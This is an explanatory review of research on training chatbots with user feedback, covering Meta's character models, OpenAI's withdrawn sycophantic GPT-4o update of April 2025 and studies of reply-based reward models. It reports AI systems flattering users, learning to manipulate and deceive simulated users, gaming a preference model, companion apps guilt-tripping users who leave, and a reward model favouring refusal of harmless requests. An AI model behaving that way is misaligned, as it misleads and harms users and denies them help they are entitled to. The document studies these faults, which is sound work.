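Some of these faults affect training less when the model compares several responses to the same conversation. The conversation's purpose and earlier mood are the same for every response, so their effects should mostly cancel out. They don't cancel completely, because a response can itself make the conversation look more like romantic role-play. They also still weaken the model, which has learned less about responses than its accuracy suggests. Late feedback and end-of-chat bias don't cancel at all, since one response may be a question or a farewell while the others are not.

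The preference model had a related problem, because scores from paired comparisons have no common level across prompts. The CharacterFlywheel team wanted to train on difficult prompts and first looked for those whose responses had low average scores. But longer conversations happened to get lower scores, and this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team instead chose prompts whose responses had widely varying scores, since adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change how much those scores vary.

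### Ranking responses that already exist

Because of these faults, Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs only as additional scores for ranking candidate training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. For each prompt from recent conversations, a model generates several responses. The team's system scores them and, if the best one passes a threshold, adds it to the examples that the next version is trained to imitate.

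This limits how far a fault can spread. Suppose a chat model writes four responses for each prompt and says goodbye in 0.7% of them. Only about 2.8% of prompts will have a goodbye among their candidates, so even a ranking model that always picked goodbyes could not raise the share above that. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy produces new responses as it changes, so it can move step by step towards whatever the reward model overrates.

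Ranking is less protective when it is repeated. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four responses, but they did so over about 10,000 training steps, so small increases in farewells could build on one another. CharacterFlywheel rebuilt its training examples for each new version too, but it tested each version on users before starting the next. Its ranking also relied mainly on the preference model, with predicted thumbs as a secondary score.

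Nie and colleagues consider using such signals in reinforcement learning an open problem. They don't report a live test that compares training with and without predicted thumbs, so it is unclear how much the thumbs contributed even in this limited role.

### When annotators disagree

Paid comparisons have errors too, especially when the question is which of two replies is more engaging. To measure how much this matters, Nie and colleagues had three annotators independently judge pairs of responses from user conversations. They made three training sets from these judgements. The first had only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, the second had all three labels for every pair, including contradictory ones, and the third had one label per pair, drawn at random from the three.

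They trained preference models on each set and tested them in two ways, on single labels drawn at random and on pairs with unanimous labels. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly by each model that scores responses separately.

| Training labels | Tested on one random label | Tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.0 | 66.8 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0 | 70.9 |
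| All labels, including conflicts | 58.9 | 70.6 |
| One random label per pair | 60.2 | 71.0 |

Disagreement in the training data did almost no harm. The model trained on one random label did as well as the one trained only on unanimous pairs, so paying three people to judge every training example would not have been worth the money here.

Disagreement in the test data was much more damaging. Training seemed to achieve almost nothing when the test used single labels, although it produced a gain of about four percentage points on the unanimous pairs. Part of the reason is that the pairs on which annotators disagree dilute the gain. If annotators agree on half the pairs and the model improves only on those, a gain of four points there becomes two points overall. On the other pairs, whether the model counts as right depends largely on which annotator's label the test used. A company that tests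 with single labels could therefore discard a better model.

Unlike the annotators' disagreements, which were probably noise, the faults in predicted thumbs are biases, so collecting more thumbs would not correct them. Nie and colleagues also caution that their result concerns a subjective quality, and that tasks requiring factual accuracy may need stricter agreement between annotators.

### The failure of version 12

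Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight versions of the character model to the public, numbered 8 to 15. It tested each version for a week against the previous one and measured two kinds of engagement. *Breadth* is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user was active. *Depth* is the average amount of activity among active users. Depth can rise because people chat more or because light users leave, so it has to be read together with breadth.

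Version 12, from November 2024, was the clearest failure. Before its release, the preference model rated Version 12's responses above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, the best result of any version. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The table compares Version 12 with the versions around it.

| Version | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal traffic | Change in depth |
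|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% |

Internal traffic means conversations that Meta's staff and contractors had with the chatbot. On those prompts, the preference model rated version 12 worse than its predecessor. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the chat model towards responses the preference model could not judge reliably. The chat model had become good at winning comparisons on the kind of user traffic the preference model was trained on, but it had not become better to talk to.

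This failure came from the preference model, which learned from paid comparisons, and not from the thumb models. Nie and colleagues still give it as one reason for keeping predicted thumbs out of reinforcement learning. If a carefully built reward can fail when a model is optimised against it, a noisier one is likely to fail sooner.

They responded with a rule to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally near 60%, and they write that later versions followed it. But version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and still did well with users, as did version 11 at 66.5%. The gap between the two win rates fits the results better, since it was 27 percentage points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version in the table. Neither warning sign is well tested, because only version 12 failed.

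Preference models also go out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the pre-recorded conversations in that month's batch, but on only 57.2% in October's batch. On conversations that the annotators themselves held with the chatbot, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. Training on the October comparisons restored most of the lost accuracy.

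Recent prompts also helped the chat model. In a live comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, the one that used prompts from the latest version's conversations had 10.6% more depth than the one that used older prompts. The newer prompts were close to on-policy data because they came from conversations with nearly the same model that was being trained.

### Engagement and benefit

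Neither team measured whether the chatbots benefited their users. Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts are a stand-in for satisfaction, and they give no retention figures for the three versions they tested. Nie and colleagues describe the characters as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but their main measures of success are breadth and depth. A person may chat longer because they enjoy it, because they are lonely, or because the character keeps misunderstanding them.

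The two kinds of signal can conflict, because a reward for hearts encourages a chatbot to end conversations early, while a reward for continuing would encourage it to prolong them. Some companion apps already make it hard to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes a test in which researchers sent farewell messages to six apps and identified six manipulative tactics in the 1,200 replies, including ignoring the goodbye and implying that the user's departure would cause emotional harm. The researchers did not examine how the companies had trained their chatbots, so the test does not show that a reward for engagement produced these replies.

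*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* gives more direct evidence. It describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users when doing so brought positive feedback. Real users may be harder to fool, but if a manipulated user presses the heart, the training label is the same as one from a satisfied user.

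## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The updated model's training included an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is still unclear how much the thumbs contributed. Meta's three test versions differed in the weight on hearts, which let the researchers measure the effect of the hearts.

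### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained right away. One had asked, as a joke, about opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times investigation that describes this exchange, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

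This is *sycophancy*, telling users what pleases them rather than what is true or useful. The model praised bad business ideas, and OpenAI wrote that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This softened the model's behaviour without retraining. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

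OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, published on 2 May, it described the training and testing in more detail.

### How much the thumbs contributed

In the first post, OpenAI describes the thumbs as an established part of training, one of the signals it uses to teach its models to apply its principles. But in the second, it says the April update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. These descriptions could both be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs in some other way, such as to select training examples, or if it added a new thumbs reward to an older one. OpenAI doesn't explain which in either post.

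The update combined changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory and the freshness of its data, among others. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once combined, and that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting it. OpenAI thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

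A simplified example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose that the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while a thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs 0.2, the candid answer leads by

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

Now suppose that another change adds a second signal with the same taste for flattery and the same weight of 0.2, leaving 0.6 for the primary reward. The candid answer's lead becomes

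0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1

Either change alone would have left the candid answer scoring higher than the flattering one. With both, each training update makes the flattering answer more likely.

To isolate the effect of the thumbs, OpenAI would have to train the same update without them and compare how sycophantic the two models were. It has published no such test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a blunter account than the company did, reporting that teams at OpenAI examined what went into the update and concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. They don't report any measurements behind that conclusion.

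There is also evidence that the problem began before the withdrawn version, which OpenAI staff called HH. The version OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. If the additional thumbs reward first appeared in HH, it can't explain GG's sycophancy.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on another kind of user feedback, according to excerpts from the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two responses to choose between, and OpenAI used what it learned from their choices in training. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or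 reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates, despite warnings from some colleagues.

These labels are pairwise preferences, so a user's tendency to rate generously cancels out. A liking for flattery can still affect the labels, because one response in the pair can be more flattering than the other.

OpenAI was less sure about memory. It had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes a broad effect more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages designed to draw out undeserved agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody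 else made little difference. The users were synthetic and the researchers supplied the profiles directly, so the effect of ChatGPT's memory could be larger or smaller.

### Why the A/B test missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. Among a handful of candidate versions, HH clearly did best. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back each day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

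The test counted the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them whether it gives better answers or flatters people, so a higher count doesn't show which it did.

Daily return may not be an independent check on approval, because flattery can also bring people back. Han and colleagues had preferred hearts partly because newcomers who gave them were more likely to stay. In this test, the return rate agreed with the approval.

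Averages also hide rare harms. Suppose an update raises the share of ratings that are thumbs up from 80% to 82% in ordinary conversations, but encourages a dangerous plan in one conversation in 200. Even if every user in those conversations pressed thumbs down, the overall share would be 0.995 × 82%, or 81.6%, which is still above the original 80%. Some of those users would probably be pleased and press thumbs up, making the share slightly higher.

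One possible reason the public reacted so differently from the people in the test is that flattery is hard to recognise in a single conversation. Someone who hears that their business idea is brilliant can't know that the chatbot says the same to everybody. Once thousands of people share their conversations online, the pattern is obvious and the praise means little. A thumbs rating records a reaction to one response, so it would not reveal this kind of fault even if everyone rated honestly.

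OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the new version, HH, and said that it felt off because it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

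### The case against rewarding thumbs

Some outside critics concluded that developers should never use thumbs as a reward. A thumb shows whether a response pleased someone but not why, and training on thumbs will reinforce any reliable way of pleasing people. Making an answer more flattering is often easier than making it more accurate, especially when the user can't check it. The critics objected that OpenAI's second post contained no promise to stop this practice, and suggested using thumbs only to assess finished models.

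In that post OpenAI defended the signal as "often useful", because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. This argument supports using thumbs down more than thumbs up. A thumbs down can reveal a broken link or a misread question that no other reward would detect, whereas a thumbs up may be for accuracy, warmth or flattery. Keeping only the thumbs down ratings would reduce the pressure towards flattery but not remove it, because people also press thumbs down when they hear something true and unwelcome.

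Using thumbs only for assessment would not remove the problem either, if developers then release whichever version gets the most approval. Suppose a company tests five versions, and approval and flattery have a correlation of 0.5 across versions. If both follow a bell curve, the winner's approval will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and its flattery about 0.58 above. Repeating this with each update would make the chatbot steadily more flattering, even if the reward never included thumbs. Still, choosing among five models exerts far less pressure than adjusting a model over thousands of training steps, so the critics' proposal should make the problem smaller.

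Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted changes might bring small improvements, but a full solution would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train their models.

### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

The critics assume that people reward sycophancy when they judge responses. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) was an early test of this assumption. It examined AI assistants trained on human feedback and found that they often wrongly admitted mistakes when a user questioned them, tailored their feedback to the user's opinions, and repeated the user's errors. It also fitted a model that used the features of two responses to predict which one people would prefer. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features.

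That study could attribute sycophancy only partly to human preferences. In the 2024 experiments, language models learned to manipulate simulated users who rewarded them for it, which showed that training on feedback could produce sycophancy. The assistants in both studies are now several generations old, and later research has complicated these findings.

Agreement is sycophantic only if the user is wrong or the claim is doubtful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore used a language model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. They applied this to three public datasets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, paid workers compared responses as if they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own questions. For Community Alignment, researchers recruited annotators in five countries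 to study differences in values.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
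| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

Chatbot Arena is the most relevant column for thumbs, because its voters were real users judging answers to their own questions. They had the strongest preference for agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 pairs. Chance could then move a figure by about 13 points either way, but 23.4 would still be clearly above zero. The preference in Chatbot Arena was about twice as strong for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF it was weaker for high-stakes claims, so the pattern depends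 on who is judging and what they are asked to do.

Even a weak preference can influence a reward model. In about half of the Chatbot Arena pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. In the rest, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. A reward model based only on agreeableness would fit this rate by scoring the more agreeable response 0.36 points higher, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.36)) is 0.59. Differences in accuracy or clarity would often outweigh that in a single pair, but a model trained with this reward can raise its score on almost any prompt by being more agreeable.

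Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a reward that slightly favours agreement affects a model as training continues. They did not train on these comparisons, but used automated judges with rubrics for values such as supportiveness. The judge using the social harmony rubric had to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained one small model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3 points after 1,000.

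The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 random values, some increased it and others reduced it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that replacing users' thumbs with an automated judge isn't enough to avoid it.

The closest evidence on real thumbs ratings comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude had confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it had written personal messages that users apparently sent word for word, and some later regretted it. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs,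 occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it doesn't just reflect more generous ratings for personal conversations than for coding. But the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful response, and the people who chose to rate may differ from those who did not. Thumbs therefore did not penalise these conversations on average, but users may have given a thumbs up for reasons other than the harmful part.

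### Ratings that diverge from results

Two experiments from 2026 compared people's ratings of AI help with a separate measure of what the help achieved. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) asked 297 people to each write two professional briefs with an AI assistant. One brief was about a four-day week for city employees and the other was about hybrid working. For the first task, the team gave about half the participants a writing aid that made them specify their goal and reader, then break the task into parts, before the assistant wrote anything. The others used an ordinary chat window, as everyone did for the second task.

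A language model shown human-graded examples scored the 594 essays from 1 to 4. The group with the aid scored 0.09 points higher on the first task and 0.07 points higher on the second, which it did without the aid. These gains are small, between a fifth and a third of the usual spread in scores. Human raters who read 107 of the essays also favoured that group, by a wider margin.

Yet the people with the aid rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and found the work more demanding. A company that chose features by these ratings would have dropped the aid, even though it improved the essays.

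The ratings came from a questionnaire after the first task, not from thumbs, and everyone was asked to answer. People who press a thumb during their own work might react differently. The participants were not necessarily wrong, either, since the aid raised the average time on the first task from 16 minutes to 28, and someone could reasonably decide that a slightly better essay was not worth it. Participants could feel the extra effort, but they had no way to compare their essay with the one they would have written without the aid.

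Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *Supporting Without Taking Over*. They asked 401 people to write about things they were grateful for, an exercise meant to improve well-being. For 199 of them, an AI agent offered questions to help them reflect, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. Each question had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The participants answered questions about their well-being before and after writing.

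Only 110 of the 199 rated any question, and about 87% of their ratings were positive. People who gave a higher share of thumbs up also reported a better experience with the system, with a correlation of 0.33. The correlations with changes in well-being were much weaker, and none was statistically significant:

- 0.15 for the balance of positive over negative feelings
- 0.07 for life satisfaction
- −0.04 for gratitude
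- −0.09 for feeling moved or uplifted

With 110 people, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. The true correlation for the balance of feelings could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.33. Nearly all the ratings were positive, which also makes a correlation harder to detect. The results show that thumbs were a better guide to how people felt about the software than to their well-being, but they don't prove that thumbs and well-being are unrelated.

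In another part of the same study, higher approval did go with greater benefit. The remaining participants had an agent that suggested wording as they typed. They rated their system more highly than the first group did, and their positive feelings rose more. But those who accepted more of the suggestions felt less ownership of what they had written, and their well-being did not improve significantly more. Bui and colleagues measured well-being right after people finished writing but not later, so they could not tell whether any of the gains lasted.

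### What developers have said since

In its first post, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. In its second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results were good. It did not promise to remove thumbs from the reward.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy. After some users complained that the new model was cold, OpenAI made it warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". In its announcement, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. The April update had lacked a separate test for this side effect. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI added checks before release for unhealthy emotional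 dependence on ChatGPT, which an A/B test might count as success because dependent users come back often.

OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to seek users' approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

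Researchers at other companies have proposed changes to the feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data for cases in which the user is wrong, and reweighting it so that these cases don't teach a model to agree with the user. They also suggest collecting feedback from a more representative group of people. Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback is still central to training, although developers now supplement it with examples generated from written principles. They think relying on users' short-term preferences may be a weakness, but acknowledge that some people may genuinely want to defer to an AI.

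OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Some of them complained that GPT-5.2, the newest model at the time, did not understand them as well as GPT-4o did.

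## Written replies to chatbots as labels

Most chatbot users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, but many write back when an answer disappoints them. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback. The others may repeat the request, point out a mistake or ask for something shorter. Researchers generally call these replies implicit feedback, although writing "This is wrong" is as deliberate as clicking thumbs down.

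A user's written reply can explain what was wrong with a chatbot's answer, which a thumbs-down can't, but it doesn't include a rating. In recent research, another language model usually reads the reply and assigns one.

### From a reply to a grade

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on grades of this kind. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of a free chatbot agreed to share. They first sampled 10,000 exchanges and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, classify each user's next message. About 82% of the messages expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Of the neutral messages the researchers checked by hand, about 86% were new requests unrelated to the answer.

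Even a related message may not be a judgement of the reply. *UPSHIFT* (2026) notes that this kind of labelling assumes users who give feedback are, on average, trying to get a response they will like better. It adds that a follow-up may instead move the task forward. Someone who gets a packing list and then asks for baby items may have found the list lacking, or may have been happy with it and thought of the baby afterwards.

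For the full dataset, Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b sort replies into five levels:

- explicit rejection, such as "You didn't answer my question"
- error correction, such as "I asked for Python, not C++"
- neutral or unclear, such as "Okay, next question"
- positive engagement, such as "That's helpful" followed by a related question
- explicit satisfaction, such as "Thanks, this solves it"

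They then relabelled a neutral message as positive if the user praised an answer within two turns of it and the two messages were similar in meaning. This added about 12,310 examples to the positive group, enlarging it by 29%. The evidence for the rule is thin, since the researchers checked only 20 cases, 90% of which supported it. They also corrected the labels on complaints about justified refusals and dropped the remaining neutral cases, which left 186,000 examples.

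From these figures, about 55,000 of the examples, or three in ten, must be positive. In the first sample, only one in eighteen of the replies with a clear opinion was positive, so most of the positive labels probably come from looser evidence than thanks or praise. The instructions to gpt-oss-120b tell it to rely on strong evidence, but they also let it grade an unclear reply by its own assessment of the answer. It could mark "Okay, next question" as positive if it rated the answer good, or as a rejection if it rated the answer poor. Some of the labels may therefore record the model's assessment of the answer rather than the user's.

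### A loss for ordered grades

With the neutral level gone, the grades run from 1 for rejection to 4 for satisfaction. WildReward doesn't predict the grade directly. It estimates the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its loss is

sum over the three cut-offs of −ln(probability given to the correct side of the cut-off)

This is *ordinal regression*, which uses the order of the grades without assuming that they are evenly spaced. The final score is

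1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

Suppose the model gives an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 of being above the three cut-offs, for a score of 2.6. If the user's reply has grade 3, the answer is above the first two cut-offs but not the third, so the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9, or about 0.72. If the reply has grade 1, the answer is above none of them, so the loss is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.4 − ln 0.9, or about 3.32.

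Unlike the squared error used for Netflix's stars, ordinal regression can learn that users rarely go from correcting an error to rejecting an answer but often go from correction to engagement. It also keeps information about how much users disagree. All three probabilities are 0.5 if half of users would reject an answer and half would be fully satisfied, but they are 1, 0.5 and 0 if half would correct it and half would engage with it. Squared error would lead to a prediction of 2.5 in both cases. But WildReward's final score is also 2.5 in both, because adding up the probabilities treats the grades as evenly spaced.

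These labels are pointwise, so the scores have a common level across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not set. On 948 held-out exchanges, WildReward was much better than reward models trained on pairs at scoring answers that pleased users above answers that didn't, when the answers were to different prompts. Some of that advantage may come from recognising the kinds of request that lead to complaints. The test labels also came from much the same automated process as the training labels, although two researchers removed complaints that seemed to be matters of personal taste.

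### Strong on hard comparisons, weaker on easier ones

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight reward models trained mostly on comparisons. In most of the tests, a model has to score the better of two responses higher, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results for the larger, 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward.

| Test | WildReward | Best rival | Rivals ahead of WildReward |
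|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 | 7 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 | 5 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 | None |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 | 4 of 8 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 | None |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 | 3 of 8 |

RM-Bench's hard level tests whether a model can pick the factually better response despite misleading differences in style and length. Three of the rivals scored below 50% on it, so they chose the worse response more often than the better one. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward does well because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. This is plausible, but WildReward was also built on Qwen3, a newer language model than those behind its rivals. The comparison doesn't include a Qwen3 model trained on ordinary paid comparisons, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from the replies. WildReward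 was only average at predicting human preferences, although it was meant to learn from human reactions.

The researchers also used WildReward to train a chat model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and DPO trained it to favour the one WildReward scored highest over the one it scored lowest. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a rival reward model, scored the responses. When the researchers chose the pairs in advance from the original model's responses, the average reached only 58.6, so most of the gain came from using on-policy data, meaning responses the model wrote as it was being trained.

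### The 572 corrected refusals

When a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, the user may complain, and the refusal is then labelled a bad answer. Meta's heart classifier had a similar bias. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find negative replies that followed refusals of harmful requests, and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data.

The table shows the effect on the smaller version of WildReward, which has 4 billion parameters. The first column of figures is the percentage of harmful prompts on which the model scored a refusal above an answer. The second is the percentage of harmless prompts on which it scored a helpful answer above a refusal.

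| Training data | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With both repairs | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without corrected refusals | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without recovered positives | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Without either | 39.7 | 95.5 |

The correction improved results on harmful prompts, but it also made the model favour refusing 28% of harmless requests, up from 3%. If both kinds of prompt count equally, the average still improves, from about 63 to 81. But most chatbots receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so a chat model trained on this reward could become noticeably less helpful. Peng and colleagues discuss the gain on harmful prompts but not the loss on harmless ones.

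So few labels could have such a large effect because refusals are rare. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that refusals made up less than 1% of the responses sampled from WildChat. At that rate, Peng and colleagues' dataset would contain fewer than 1,900 refusals, and the 572 corrections would affect a large share of them. Refusals also tend to use similar wording, so the model may have learned that refusing is good without learning when to refuse. Adding more examples of harmless requests that a chatbot wrongly refused might help the model learn this.

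Users' praise can mislead in the same direction as their complaints. Liu and colleagues found that people sometimes praise a chatbot for complying with an inappropriate request, and that some do so to coax it into further harmful answers. Correcting the labels based on complaints leaves these positive labels in place.

### When the labelling model misreads a reply

Estimates of the share of replies that count as feedback differ between studies. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify messages from an earlier release of WildChat. About 36% of the messages after the first in each conversation were new attempts at a request that included some feedback, twice the share that Peng and colleagues found. The two teams used different categories, but both found that only 1–2% of replies contained praise.

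Language models also miss much of the feedback in users' messages. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o mini's. Even with an improved prompt, GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. Newer models are probably better. Peng and colleagues saw little noise in their final examples, but they checked only 100 of them by hand.

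In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) got a less reassuring result when a second labelling model, Qwen3-32B, relabelled 30,000 examples from the WildReward data. It labelled about half the replies unclear, although Peng and colleagues had already removed the ones they considered neutral. A small model that Kongsilp trained on the original labels classified "I guess that'll do" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. It made the same mistake with a user who thanked the chatbot warmly for trying and left to look elsewhere.

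To see what such mistakes do over time, Kongsilp trained a small language model to shop in a simulated store. Each night it trained on the day's attempts that a separate model had marked as successes after reading the customers' replies. In three of the five runs in one experiment, the shopping model almost stopped buying anything after the first night. In each of those three runs, it had trained on one to three failed attempts that ended with a polite goodbye.

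A later reading model first checked whether the reply gave a clear verdict on the result. With this model, four of five runs did nearly as well for two weeks as runs that learned from the true outcomes. By day 60 they had lost most of their gains, even though nearly all of the attempts they learned from had been successes. Clear approval was so rare that they had only about two examples a day to learn from. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline.

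Even a correctly read reply can be a wrong label if the user can't tell whether the chatbot succeeded. In a simulated customer-service test, customers could not see the database in which the chatbot was supposed to change their bookings, and they often thanked it after it had failed. Of the conversations accepted by the model that read the replies, about 80% were failures. The larger of the two chatbots completed 23% of tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so the labels don't account for the whole decline. The users in all these experiments were simulated and the models were very small, but Meta's users had a similar problem when giving hearts to factual answers.

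### Do complaints improve the next answer?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from the fact that someone complained. They collected 20,000 conversations in which a user had been dissatisfied. They then used GPT-4o mini to write better answers, in one version from the original request alone and in the other from the request, the first answer and the complaint. Finally, they trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give these answers to the original requests.

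The table shows the results of training on WildChat conversations, measured with two tests scored by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer, more complex questions from real users. The tests use different scales, and higher is better on both.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
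| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good and bad labels only, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random conversations, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Complaints, new answers written without them | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complaints, new answers written with them | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints produced the best models on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it worked less well than ignoring them. Random conversations also worked better on WildBench than ones with complaints. Training with KTO had mixed results.

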